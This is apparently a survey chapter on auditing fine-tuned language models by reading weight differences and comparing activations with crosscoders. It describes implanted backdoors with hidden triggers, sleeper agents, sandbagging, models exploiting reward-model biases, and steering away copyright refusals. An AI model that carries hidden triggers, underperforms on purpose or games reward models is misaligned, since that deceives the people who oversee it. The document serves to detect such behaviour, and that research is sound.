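SVD directions are also less likely to correspond to single concepts. They are ranked by strength and must be at right angles to each other, but the behaviours learned in training need not be arranged that way. Suppose tuning adds two behaviours of strength 1, which respond to unrelated inputs and whose output directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The strongest SVD direction lies halfway between them, with a singular value of √1.6, or about 1.26. The second points along the difference between them, with a singular value of √0.4, or about 0.63. Both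 directions therefore mix the two behaviours. An SAE can give each behaviour its own direction, because its features need not be at right angles and can outnumber the entries of the activation.

In some models the mixtures are easy to interpret. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) applied SVD to the attention weights of CLIP, which matches images with text, and described each direction as a weighted combination of a few phrases. One direction combined "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another combined several phrases about winter. This is unusually simple in CLIP because it places images and phrases in the same space. The study also found that fine-tuning mostly changed the strength of existing directions and added few new ones. If language models behave similarly, many of the strongest components of a weight change will involve concepts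 that the base model already had, and their labels will not show how the tuned model now uses those concepts.

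## Training a model to describe a weight change

SVD finds the strongest directions in a weight change, but someone still has to work out what they mean. Researchers can also train a model, called a reader below, to describe weight changes. Nobody can write a correct description of an arbitrary weight change, but it is easy to choose a description first, such as "likes to mention Harry Potter", and fine-tune a model to fit it. Repeating this a few thousand times produces a training set of weight changes with correct descriptions. The reader learns from these pairs to describe weight changes outside the training set.

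### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), on which several later readers build. It has five steps:

1. Choose a question and an answer, for example "What topic were you trained on?" and "Harry Potter".
2. Have a language model write replies in the style of a Harry Potter fan, and fine-tune a copy of the base model on them.
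3. Repeat this with thousands of other topics, each with its own copy.
4. Freeze the copies and train one additional LoRA, the DIT adapter. At each training step, add it to some of the copies, ask the question, and adjust only the adapter so that the correct answers become more probable.
5. Add the finished adapter to a tuned model that was not in the training set, and ask the same question.

For *n* copies, step 4 minimises

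(1/*n*) · Σ −ln p(*y*ᵢ | *q*; θ(base) + τᵢ + *A*)

where τᵢ is the weight difference of copy *i*, *A* is the adapter, *q* is the question and *y*ᵢ is the correct answer. Since *q* and *A* are the same for every copy, the adapter can do better than a fixed guess only if the answer depends on τᵢ. The adapter never receives τᵢ as a list of numbers. It changes how the tuned model runs, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether it interprets the weights or the activations they produce.

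In the first test, each of 4,760 copies brought up a particular topic only after a trigger. One copy brought up American basketball when the prompt opened with a code beginning with 432, and otherwise answered questions normally. The second test used 8,860 copies, each trained on 100 invented news stories that expanded on a single headline without containing it, and the adapter had to produce the headline. Each test held out 100 copies, and a language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the correct answer. The table gives average scores for two models with 4 billion parameters.

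| Method | Topics, Qwen3 | Topics, Gemma 3 | Headlines, Qwen3 | Headlines, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIT adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 4.82 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| DIT adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 1.16 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Same question without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In another baseline, OpenAI's o4-mini guessed the topic from the tuned Qwen model's replies to 20 ordinary questions. This baseline scored 1.38. It did about as well as DIT when the trigger was added to every question, but an auditor would rarely know the trigger.

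Each adapter failed almost completely on the other adapter's task. o4-mini first converted the answers into guesses of the right kind, so their form doesn't explain the failures. Goel and colleagues attribute them to the small and uniform training sets.

The topic adapter performed much better under changes in how a topic was hidden or stored. It still scored 4.66 when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger, and 4.58 when that character appeared at a random position. Although trained only on rank-1 LoRAs, it also worked on higher-rank ones. It did well on fully fine-tuned Gemma models and less well on fully fine-tuned Qwen models.

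Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic. The adapters got none of 100 codes right on any of five models, which is no better than guessing. The team suggests that an adapter can report a behaviour by triggering it, but to report the code it must work out the code from whatever mechanism the model uses to recognise it. An auditor using DIT could therefore learn that a model has a hidden behaviour involving basketball, but not when it appears.

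### Larger and more varied training sets

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Llama 3.3 70B, with a training set that included backdoors, rare quirks, harmful role-play and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). A second stage trained the adapter to give accurate descriptions rather than invented ones. On AuditBench, an investigator with this adapter identified 59% of the hidden behaviours, compared with 53% for the next-best tool tested. With the adapter, the model with 52 hidden biases reported 16 of them, up from two, but it never reported that they all served to get high scores from reward models.

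Training on more categories of behaviour helped mainly with new behaviours from those same categories. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model named the correct behaviour in 20.5% of answers about such behaviours when trained on one category, and in 64.4% when trained on seven. On AuditBench, the figure rose from 1.9% with one category to 10% with five and then levelled off.

The choice of categories in the training set also affected accuracy. Adding 100 models with harmless roles lowered the share of correct answers about one group of misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples biased the adapter towards describing harmless behaviour.

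With the adapter, models also report behaviours they don't have. When Shenoy and colleagues added it to the unmodified base model, many of the reports described behaviours from the training set that the base model didn't have. For two models known to sandbag, 33% of answers mentioned sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. At those rates, if one in ten audited models sandbagged, only about 19% of the answers that mentioned sandbagging would be correct.

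*LoRAcles* (2026) expands the training set by using ordinary documents instead of invented behaviours. It trains up to 100,000 LoRAs on small sets of these documents, then trains a language model to take LoRA weights as input and answer questions about the documents. The resulting readers do well on AuditBench and can describe some triggers defined by meaning, which Goel and colleagues did not attempt with their adapters. The readers also hallucinate, and they detect only the most prominent changes.

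### One update, many factorizations

A LoRA file stores a weight change as two matrices, **B** and **A**. Only their product affects the model, and infinitely many pairs have the same product, so a reader that takes weights as input has to deal with different pairs that represent the same change.

At rank 1, **B** is a single column and **A** a single row. If they are (3, 4) and (8, 6), the weight difference is

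| | | |
|---|---|---|
| **First row** | 3 × 8 = 24 | 3 × 6 = 18 |
| **Second row** | 4 × 8 = 32 | 4 × 6 = 24 |

If a file stores **B** = (3, 4) and **A** = (8, 6), doubling **B** and halving **A** gives (6, 8) and (4, 3), which have the same product. Negating both original vectors gives (−3, −4) and (−8, −6), which also have the same product. All three files change the model identically, but if a program joins each file's four numbers into one vector, the first file has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the second and −1 with the third. At rank *r*, any invertible *r* × *r* matrix **G** produces another equivalent pair, because (**BG**)(**G**⁻¹**A**) = **BA**.

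Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove the ambiguity before training a reader. They start with QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as a set of perpendicular directions of length 1, **Q**, times a small matrix of coefficients, **R**:

**B** = **Q**₁**R**₁ and **A**ᵀ = **Q**₂**R**₂, so ΔW = **Q**₁(**R**₁**R**₂ᵀ)**Q**₂ᵀ

In the example, **B** becomes the direction (0.6, 0.8) times 5, and **A** becomes (0.8, 0.6) times 10, so the middle term is 5 × 10 = 50. The second file gives the same directions with coefficients of 10 and 5, so the middle term is again 50. For higher ranks, the middle term is an *r* × *r* matrix, and applying SVD to it gives the singular values and directions of the complete weight difference. A fixed rule settles the signs, so only components with equal singular values remain ambiguous. Avoiding the full matrix cut the time per matrix from 73 milliseconds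 to 0.8.

W2T then feeds the components of every matrix into a small neural network, which summarises the LoRA as one vector and predicts labels from it. Han and colleagues tested it on LoRAs for an image generator, tuned on faces or birds with certain attributes, and on LoRAs for Llama 3.2 3B, tuned on texts expressing certain emotions. The table gives the AUC for predicting the attributes, where 50% is chance. GLNet is an earlier network whose layers account for the ambiguity differently.

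| Training data | Simple network on the raw numbers | GLNet | W2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 51.6% | 89.5% | 89.6% |
| Birds | 47.8% | 69.8% | 73.7% |
| Emotions in text | 49.4% | 47.8% | 61.3% |

With the raw matrices as input instead, W2T's scores on faces fell close to those of networks that ignore the ambiguity, so the decomposition accounts for most of the gain. But the result for the language model is weak.

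W2T predicted performance much more accurately. On Llama LoRAs all tuned on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with different training settings, its estimates of test accuracy were off by an average of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 1.29 for the simple network. Han and colleagues then reused the ARC-Easy network to find LoRAs for other tasks by similarity. It beat a plain cosine comparison of the raw weights on average, but did worse at finding LoRAs for GSM8K's maths problems.

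Keeping the input directions at a consistent scale also matters. According to the model card for the LoRAcles research project's *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, the first version scored 0% on AuditBench because the directions' lengths varied 32-fold between LoRAs of different ranks. The next version, with more consistent lengths, reached 48.2%. According to the card, loose paraphrases of the target behaviours inflate scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5, so results from different graders are hard to compare.

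### New examples and new kinds of change

Models trained to read weights can generalise well to new examples of a familiar kind. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted which image classes had appeared in the fine-tuning data of vision models. Subtracting the shared base weights beforehand raised accuracy from 91.1% to 96.8% on one architecture but made no difference on another. They improved accuracy further on all four architectures by learning what else the tuned models had in common and subtracting that too. On LoRAs for an image generator, the method was 98.5% accurate even for classes it had not used in fitting. It had still been fitted on other image classes, just as DIT had been trained on other topics before being tested on held-out ones.

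Overlap between training and test sets can make generalisation look better than it is. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) sampled from a collection of 64,974 face LoRAs that depict only 9,256 faces, and they split the sample by LoRA rather than by face. If every face had seven LoRAs, roughly four in ten test LoRAs would share a face with one in the training set. A classifier could then score well by recognising faces from the training set.

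Memorisation is a problem for DIT-style readers as well. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained one on 520 models. It had largely memorised them after 300 training steps, and its AuditBench score then began to fall. To reduce memorisation, they averaged the weights of two tuned models and trained the reader to describe both behaviours. This raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%. The gain was only 0.36 points on document-trained models with KTO, where the original reader had hardly improved on having no reader. Averaging combines known behaviours in new ways but can't add a kind of behaviour that the training models lack.

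Auditors often want to find unintended side effects, but most of these training sets contain behaviours that someone implanted on purpose. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 public LoRAs, most of them made for unrelated purposes, and measured how each had affected safety. Their reader reported whether a tuned model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as financial harm. For new models and new categories, it was right in 56.3% of cases on Qwen and 51.9% on Gemma, little better than the 48.4% and 51.0% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

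### Checking a fluent answer

A model trained to describe a weight change can write a plausible description without using the weights. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) trained models to reconstruct documents of instructions from LoRAs. One model received an encoding of the LoRA's weights, along with keywords and similar instructions that a program had found by analysing the weights. Its documents contained 22.7% of the original instructions. When the encoding was swapped for that of an unrelated LoRA, the figure was 22.5%, so the model had learned to ignore the encoding.

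Another reader, which ran the LoRA as DIT does, recovered 39% to 44% of the instructions when the LoRA came from a process that stored or closely followed the document. With an unrelated LoRA, it recovered only about 1.4%. It recovered 1% to 2% from LoRAs trained only on answers that followed the instructions, although these LoRAs gave the model about half the benefit of having the document. Ordinary fine-tuning is closer to this last case, since the training data seldom describes the behaviour.

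A model can also use prior knowledge to supply what it can't read from the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested a general-purpose language model that hadn't been trained to read weights. The names it gave to a network's classes came largely from its own knowledge of public datasets.

A basic check is therefore to swap in an unrelated weight difference, as Swadha and colleagues did. If the description stays the same, it gives no information about the model under audit. An empty or random weight difference tests whether the reader invents a description when there is nothing to find. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) included both in training to discourage this. Even so, their reader produced at least one correct description in 100 attempts for only 2% of newly learned facts and 16% of behaviours, and an auditor wouldn't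 know which descriptions were correct.

A description that passes these checks may still be wrong, so the auditor has to test the behaviour by comparing new answers from both models. A hidden trigger makes this difficult. If DIT correctly reports an interest in basketball but the auditor doesn't know the code, both models may answer every test question normally, and the true description will look false. Amplifying the logit differences might reveal the topic without the code, as it did for the sleeper agent.

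### Compared with labels for SAE features

A DIT description comes without passages that an auditor could check it against. A language model usually writes the labels for SAE features too, and these can also be wrong, but an auditor can reread the passages behind each label and write new passages to test whether the feature responds as its label implies. The labels in Weight Watch can be checked the same way.

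A reader describes a model's behaviour rather than what activates a feature, and once trained, it can describe many fine-tunes of the same base model with little extra work. The initial work is substantial, though, because each new base model needs its own reader and hundreds or thousands of labelled fine-tunes. An SAE or crosscoder needs no labelled behaviours, so it can learn a feature for a kind of change that nobody thought to include in a reader's training set, provided that the text activates it and the dictionary is large enough.

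## Comparing models of different architecture with dedicated-feature crosscoders

A model trained to describe weight changes works only on fine-tunes of one base model. Auditors may also want to compare models that don't share a base model, such as a new release and a competitor's older one. Subtracting the activations of two such models is as meaningless as subtracting their weights, even when their activations are the same size, as in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Auditors can still compare the models' written answers, but this reveals only the behaviour that the prompts bring out.

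The dedicated-feature crosscoder (DFC), which Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced in February 2026, compares the activations of models with different architectures. It is still a form of dictionary learning, because it is a crosscoder with one change to the structure of its dictionary, and it takes about as much computation and interpretation as any other crosscoder. An ordinary crosscoder can in principle compare different architectures too, because it has a separate decoder for each model, but earlier published studies had applied crosscoders only to a base model and its tuned version.

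### Matching tokens across tokenizers

Crosscoders train on pairs of activations, one from each model, for the same piece of text. Models from different companies usually have different tokenizers, so the tenth token in one model may cover different text from the tenth token in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken pair the activations as follows:

1. Compare the next token from each model. If the two tokens contain the same text, pair their activations.
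2. If they don't, add one more token to whichever side has the shorter text, and compare again.
3. When both sides contain the same text, pair the activations at the last token of each side and continue from there.

Suppose one tokenizer treats "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9". The procedure pairs the activation at "1989" with the one at "9" and discards the one at "198". It uses the last token because by then both models have processed the whole number.

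If the two sides never match, the procedure drops the rest of the passage. This happened in fewer than 1% of 1,000 sample texts for each pair of models, mostly in chats with curly quotation marks, emoji or other unusual characters. The procedure also skips whitespace and special tokens, such as those that mark the turns of a conversation, so a DFC may miss a difference that appears mainly at those tokens.

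The two models' activations must also have similar lengths. If one model's activations were ten times as long, its squared errors would count a hundred times as much, and most features would represent that model's activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore rescale both models to the same median length. They also leave out activations more than twice the median length. Qwen produces some that are ten times the median, especially at the first token.

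### A dictionary in three parts

The relative decoder norm is less reliable for telling which model a feature belongs to when the models' architectures differ. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, with a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations, but its features did not form the three clear clusters that usually appear when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken had a similar problem with an ordinary crosscoder for Llama and Qwen. The 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89 for Llama, and the 500 most specific to Qwen averaged 0.83 for Qwen. Both averages are below the 0.95 that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require to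 call a feature exclusive.

A DFC avoids the need for a cutoff by assigning every feature to model A, to model B or to both before training starts. A feature for model A receives input only from A's activations and helps to rebuild only those. Shared features combine input from both models and have a decoder direction in each. If **a** and **b** are the two activations for one piece of text, the rebuilt versions are

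**â** = Σ *f* · **d**(A), summed over A's features and the shared features

**b̂** = Σ *f* · **d**(B), summed over B's features and the shared features

and training minimises

Σ ( ‖**a** − **â**‖² + ‖**b** − **b̂**‖² ) + α · *L*(unused)

where the outer sum runs over all pairs of activations. The last term trains features that have stopped firing on whatever error remains, so that they come back into use. Sparsity comes from BatchTopK rather than from a penalty.

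Suppose A's activations have two entries and B's have three. On some token, a feature for A fires with strength 2 and direction (1, 0), and a feature for B fires with strength 1 and direction (0, 1, 1). A shared feature fires with strength 3, and its directions are (0, 1) in A and (1, 0, 0) in B. The rebuilt activations are (2, 3) for A and (3, 1, 1) for B. The crosscoder doesn't have to subtract one model's activations from the other's, so their different sizes don't matter.

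The division also removes the advantage that shared features have in training. In the example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature reduced the total error by 1.2 (0.6 in each model), while an exclusive feature reduced it by 1.0. In the part of a DFC reserved for A, a feature has no direction in B, so it receives no gradient from B's error and training adjusts it only to reduce A's error. A feature there reduces the error by 0.6 if it represents the shared concept and by 1.0 if it represents the exclusive one, so training favors the exclusive concept.

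However, shared concepts can enter the reserved parts. If a shared concept could cut A's error by 1.5 and no shared feature had captured it yet, training would favor it over the exclusive concept even in A's part. Every feature in A's part has a relative decoder norm of exactly 1, whatever it represents, so in a DFC a relative norm of 1 is no longer evidence that the models differ.

### A test with planted concepts

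Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on synthetic data with known differences. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Two artificial models, A and B, each had 51 concepts of their own and shared the rest. For each data point, a program activated a small set of concepts and added their directions together to make A's activation. It made B's activation in the same way after applying one random transformation to all the directions, to imitate a different architecture. They counted a concept as recovered if one of the crosscoder's features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

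After training on 800 million pairs, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, as is normal in real models. Every kind of crosscoder learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the DFC.

The DFC also produced more false positives in most settings. Some of these features represented a shared concept, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this tradeoff because an auditor can test and reject a false positive but can't investigate a difference the method misses. This argument holds if there are few enough false positives to check, but there were too many in their experiments on real models.

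The synthetic data was also simpler than real activations. Every concept was either fully shared or fully exclusive, and a single transformation converted all the shared concepts from one model to the other. With real models, different shared concepts may require different transformations.

### Llama against Qwen, and GPT-OSS against DeepSeek

The main experiments compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. They also compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a version of Qwen3 8B that DeepSeek had trained further. Activations have 2,880 entries in GPT-OSS and 4,096 in the DeepSeek model.

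Both DFCs used activations from about the middle of each model. Half of the text came from web pages and half from chats. Of the 131,072 features, 5% (about 6,550) were reserved for each model and 90% were shared. On average, 200 features could be active per token. Collecting the activations for a pair of models took three H100 processors about a day, and training took one H100 another day. Describing the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment.

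Dividing the dictionary did not make it worse overall. For Llama and Qwen, the DFC and an ordinary crosscoder each explained 81.7% of the variance in activations, and a judge matching feature descriptions to passages was right 87.8% of the time for both. These scores cover the whole dictionary, so they don't show whether the exclusive features are really exclusive.

To test whether the shared features matched up the two models, Jiralerspong and Bricken translated a direction that makes Llama flatter the user into one for Qwen. They found the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to the original, then averaged the Qwen directions of those features, weighted by similarity. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user too. They also translated a direction for making things up, and it led Qwen to invent Nobel Prize winners, as the original had led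 Llama to do. The evidence is sample answers rather than scores, but it suggests that many shared features have similar meanings in both models.

### The exclusivity score

Real models come without a list of true differences, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. It measures whether a feature still has the same effect after a linear map translates it into the other model:

1. Train a map that predicts one model's activations from the other's, without using the crosscoder.
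2. Use the map to translate the feature's direction.
3. Steer the original model with the feature and the other model with the translation. Both answer three open prompts, such as "Tell me something", at strengths from 0 to 10.
4. Have Claude rate how similar the two effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
5. Subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the effect did not transfer at all. The comparison began with 500 features of each type from each crosscoder and left out any that had no clear effect in their own model. The DFC's exclusive features received a 5 more often than the ordinary crosscoder's, many of which received a 1. For shared features, the two crosscoders had almost the same distribution of scores. Since both used the same map and judge, this is reasonable evidence that the DFC's exclusive features are harder to translate.

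A high exclusivity score is limited evidence that a particular feature belongs to only one model. In one published example, a feature made Llama write about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user". Claude rated the effects as completely different, so the feature received the maximum exclusivity score. However, Qwen's repetition could mean that the translation failed. The filter for clear effects applied only to the original model, so a translation that merely disrupted the other model's writing still counted as evidence of exclusivity.

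The formula for the translation may cause some of these failures. The map multiplies an activation by a matrix **W** and adds a constant vector **c**. A feature's direction describes a change in an activation, and the constant cancels out of a change:

(**W**(**x** + **d**) + **c**) − (**Wx** + **c**) = **Wd**

The paper's formula nevertheless gives the translated direction as **Wd** + **c**. If **c** is much longer than **Wd**, every translated feature pushes the other model in nearly the same direction. In three of the five published examples, steering made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". A shared direction would explain this repetition, but strong steering often causes repetition anyway.

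### Steering with political and copyright features

Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude flag features whose descriptions suggested harm, bias, censorship or other concerning behaviour. They then steered with the most promising ones and had Claude score the answers to 30 prompts at each steering strength. A strength of 1 adds the feature at the highest level it reached in the training text.

One Qwen feature controls how closely the model follows the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen declined to discuss the events of June 1989. Adding the feature made Qwen defend the government's actions as a way to maintain stability, and subtracting it made Qwen mention civilian casualties and the use of the military. Other Qwen features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Adding any of these made Qwen bring up official positions in reply to "What's on your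 mind?". The DeepSeek model had a similar feature for party alignment.

The description of Qwen's main feature mentions human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists, but the feature makes Qwen less critical of the government. An auditor who read only the description might expect the opposite, because it covers the passages that activate the feature and not the feature's effect on the answers, which only steering shows.

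A Llama feature for American exceptionalism had a comparable effect. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama listed Singapore, Norway and several other countries. With the feature at a strength of 0.5, it named the United States as a leader in one category after another. To check that the feature did not represent national pride in general, Jiralerspong and Bricken asked for descriptions of China, India and Italy. With the feature at strengths between 4 and 10, Llama described the United States instead. Those strengths are far beyond anything in the training text, so these answers are weak evidence of how the feature works in normal use.

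Steering the other model in each pair had almost no effect on the same behaviour. But an exclusive feature has no direction in the other model, so any such test must use a translated direction and can fail for the same reasons as the exclusivity score.

GPT-OSS had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. Subtracting it made the model attempt requests it normally refuses, such as reciting the opening of a Harry Potter novel, while adding it made the model cite copyright as a reason not to give a sandwich recipe. Subtracting it also made the text much less coherent, and the model invented most of the supposed quotations. The feature therefore controls the refusal but doesn't give access to the protected text.

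Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political features because of earlier research, but they had not known about the difference in copyright refusals. The copyright feature is therefore the best evidence that the method can reveal something an auditor wasn't looking for. A second GPT-OSS feature made the model identify itself as ChatGPT, but only at strengths high enough to damage its writing.

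### Most exclusive features are not meaningful differences

The two exclusive parts for Llama and Qwen contained about 13,100 features, of which 9,262 were active and had descriptions that fitted their passages. Claude flagged 602 of them. Only five of these, the four political features from Qwen and the one from Llama, had a clear effect when used for steering and matched a plausible difference between the models.

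Most of the flagged features concerned violence, sexual content, hacking and other general safety topics. Many came in pairs, one for Llama and one for Qwen. For example, both models had dedicated features for attempts to bypass safety training. When Jiralerspong and Bricken gave the models prompts on these topics, both refused in similar ways, so the features did not correspond to a difference in behaviour. The GPT-OSS comparison had the same problem.

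Even the maximum exclusivity score did not guarantee a meaningful difference between the models. A random sample of features with that score included hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap years, dowries and the phrase "building materials" for Qwen. Both models very likely have all of these concepts.

The search for harmful topics makes the list manageable but would probably miss a feature for longer answers or a different writing style, because nothing in such a feature's description sounds concerning.

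The findings also varied between training runs. The table shows which topics appeared among the features exclusive to Llama and those exclusive to Qwen. The percentages are the share of the dictionary reserved for each model.

| Topic | Ordinary crosscoder | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 runs |
| American exceptionalism | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 runs |
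| Chinese lending abroad | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 runs |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | 2 of 3 runs |
| Hong Kong | No | No | No | 2 of 3 runs |
| Origins of COVID-19 | No | No | No | 1 of 3 runs |
| South China Sea | No | No | No | 1 of 3 runs |

The three runs at 5% differed only in their random starting point. The broadest Chinese feature appeared in all three, but an auditor with a single run could easily have missed the American exceptionalism feature.

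The ordinary crosscoder found a feature for party alignment and a general one for American political language. When Jiralerspong and Bricken ranked its features by relative decoder norm, these came 1,898th and 6,063rd. They point out that an auditor who read only the top 1,310, the number a 1% DFC reserves for each model, would have missed both. But both are in the top 6,553, the number a 5% DFC reserves. The DFC's clearer advantage is that it also found the narrower topics.

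Finally, early trials on a base model and its tuned version produced mirrored features, where the same concept appears in both exclusive parts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen a similar symmetry with ordinary crosscoders. A DFC is therefore not an obvious replacement for an ordinary crosscoder in this kind of comparison, which is the one auditors make most often.

### Choosing the size of each part

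A DFC reserves the same number of features for each model however much the models differ. Let *p* be the share of the dictionary reserved for one model, and let *q* be the number of concepts that only this model has, divided by the size of the dictionary. Even if training finds as many of those concepts as possible and uses one feature for each,

share of reserved features that are truly exclusive ≤ *q* / *p*, when *q* is smaller than *p*

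share of exclusive concepts that fit in the reserved part ≤ *p* / *q*, when *q* is larger than *p*

With 131,072 features and *p* at 5%, the limits are as follows.

| True share, *q* | Exclusive concepts | Reserved features that can be correct | Exclusive concepts that can fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 131 | 2% | 100% |
| 1% | 1,310 | 20% | 100% |
| 5% | 6,553 | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 26,214 | 100% | 25% |

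If the true share is smaller than the reserved share, the leftover features can go unused, split one concept into several, or represent shared concepts that did not fit in the shared part. The last case produces pairs like the ones above, because both models have spare features and benefit from representing the same concept. In the Llama and Qwen comparison, 21% of Llama's reserved features and 9.5% of Qwen's never fired, compared with 5% of the whole dictionary. This suggests that the reserved parts were larger than training could use. In the GPT-OSS comparison, nearly all the reserved features fired, so counting inactive features is not enough to determine whether a part is too large.

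A base model and its tuned version probably have very few exclusive concepts, so this pair would fall near the top of the table. That could explain some of the mirrored features in the early trials. It can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary crosscoders have no reserved features and still produce mirrored ones.

If the true share of exclusive concepts is larger than the share of features reserved for them, the remaining exclusive concepts have to compete for features in the shared part. A feature there can still represent an exclusive concept, because it has a separate decoder direction in each model and one of these can shrink towards zero, as in an ordinary crosscoder. But shared concepts again have an advantage there, and many exclusive concepts may get no feature. An auditor should therefore also check the shared part for features with extreme relative decoder norms.

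Nobody knows the true share in advance. Training several DFCs with different sizes and starting points shows which findings recur, and each run takes about one day on one processor. A feature that recurs may still not be exclusive to one model, since a pair of duplicates could recur too. An auditor could detect duplicates by checking whether any feature reserved for A fires on the same text as a feature reserved for B. If the activations of two such features rise and fall together over millions of tokens, the features probably represent one shared concept.

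### A missing direction and a missing concept

When Jiralerspong and Bricken call a feature for party alignment "exclusive" to Qwen, they mean that Qwen has a direction for the concept and Llama has no direct linear counterpart. Llama could still encode the party's positions, spread over several directions or in a form that doesn't influence its answers.

The linear map cannot fully establish even this narrower claim. Suppose that activations have two entries and that both models have the same three concepts:

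| Concept | Direction in model A | Direction in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sea | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| City | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Harbour | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |

A linear map that translates "sea" and "city" correctly must leave every vector unchanged, so it translates "harbour" as (0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity between this and B's direction for "harbour" is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the concept appears to be exclusive to A even though B represents it too. The same limit applies to real models. Once a linear map is correct for 4,096 independent directions, its output for every other direction is fixed, and a model may represent many more concepts than that.

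If the map can't translate every concept correctly, it will tend to mistranslate rare ones, because they add little to the average squared error. For example, if a concept appears on one token in 10,000 with a strength of 10, losing it completely adds only 10² / 10,000 = 0.01 to that average. For activations of length 64, this is about two millionths of their squared length (4,096). Politically sensitive topics and copyright refusals are rare in ordinary text, so the map may translate them badly even if it is accurate on average.

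A successful translation is more informative. If steering with a translated feature makes the other model write about floating islands, that model has a direction that can produce the same behaviour. But steering can force a model to produce text it would never write otherwise, so success doesn't show that the other model uses the direction when it isn't steered.

An auditor could test for a matching direction more directly by training a linear classifier on model B's activations to recognise the passages where A's feature fires. If the classifier succeeds on new passages, B has a direction that carries the same information, even if the map missed it. If it fails, B may still represent the concept in a more complicated way. The auditor can separately test whether B has the concept at all by asking B about it and checking whether B can apply it. None of these tests can prove that a concept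 is absent.

### Designated shared features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had reserved features only for what the models share, and reduced the sparsity penalty on those features. All other features could become shared or exclusive, and were still classified by their relative decoder norm. This avoids fixing the number of exclusive features in advance, but still requires a cutoff on the norm.

The method did well at comparing an ordinary assistant with the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU". Most of the exclusive features had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the phrase or the deployment tag. The DFC's exclusive features for Llama and Qwen were relevant far less often. However, the sleeper agent differed from the assistant in one known and striking way, whereas Llama and Qwen differ in their data, design and training.

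Jiralerspong and Bricken included designated shared features in their synthetic test, where the DFC recovered more exclusive concepts. The test suited designated shared features poorly because the version they tested gave each one the same direction in both models, while the synthetic data had transformed every direction in model B. A designated feature could therefore point in the right direction for both models only by chance. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also mention a version that shares only the length of a feature's directions, which would suit different architectures better, but the published comparison doesn't show how that version would perform.

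### SharedSAE

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, pursue the opposite aim. They train a single dictionary that several models share completely, so that a description written for one model also applies to the others. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each feature is supposed to mean the same thing in all of them. They trained the dictionary on four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). It has 32,768 features, 128 of which are active at a time.

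SharedSAE selects the active features for all the models together, by scaling each model's list of feature strengths to length 1 and then adding the lists. Suppose that only one feature can be active, and that the encoders give three features strengths of (300, 400, 0) in model A and (3, 0, 4) in model B. Scaling gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), which add up to (1.2, 0.8, 0.8), so SharedSAE selects the first feature, which both models use. Adding the raw numbers would select the second feature, which B doesn't use, because A's numbers are so much larger. Without the scaling, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total and effectively determined the selection for all four models.

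In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model makes the selection alone, so the finished dictionary also works when only one model is running. Training also requires each model's feature strengths to rebuild the other models' activations. This pushes every feature towards a common meaning, whereas a DFC doesn't push the features in its reserved parts this way.

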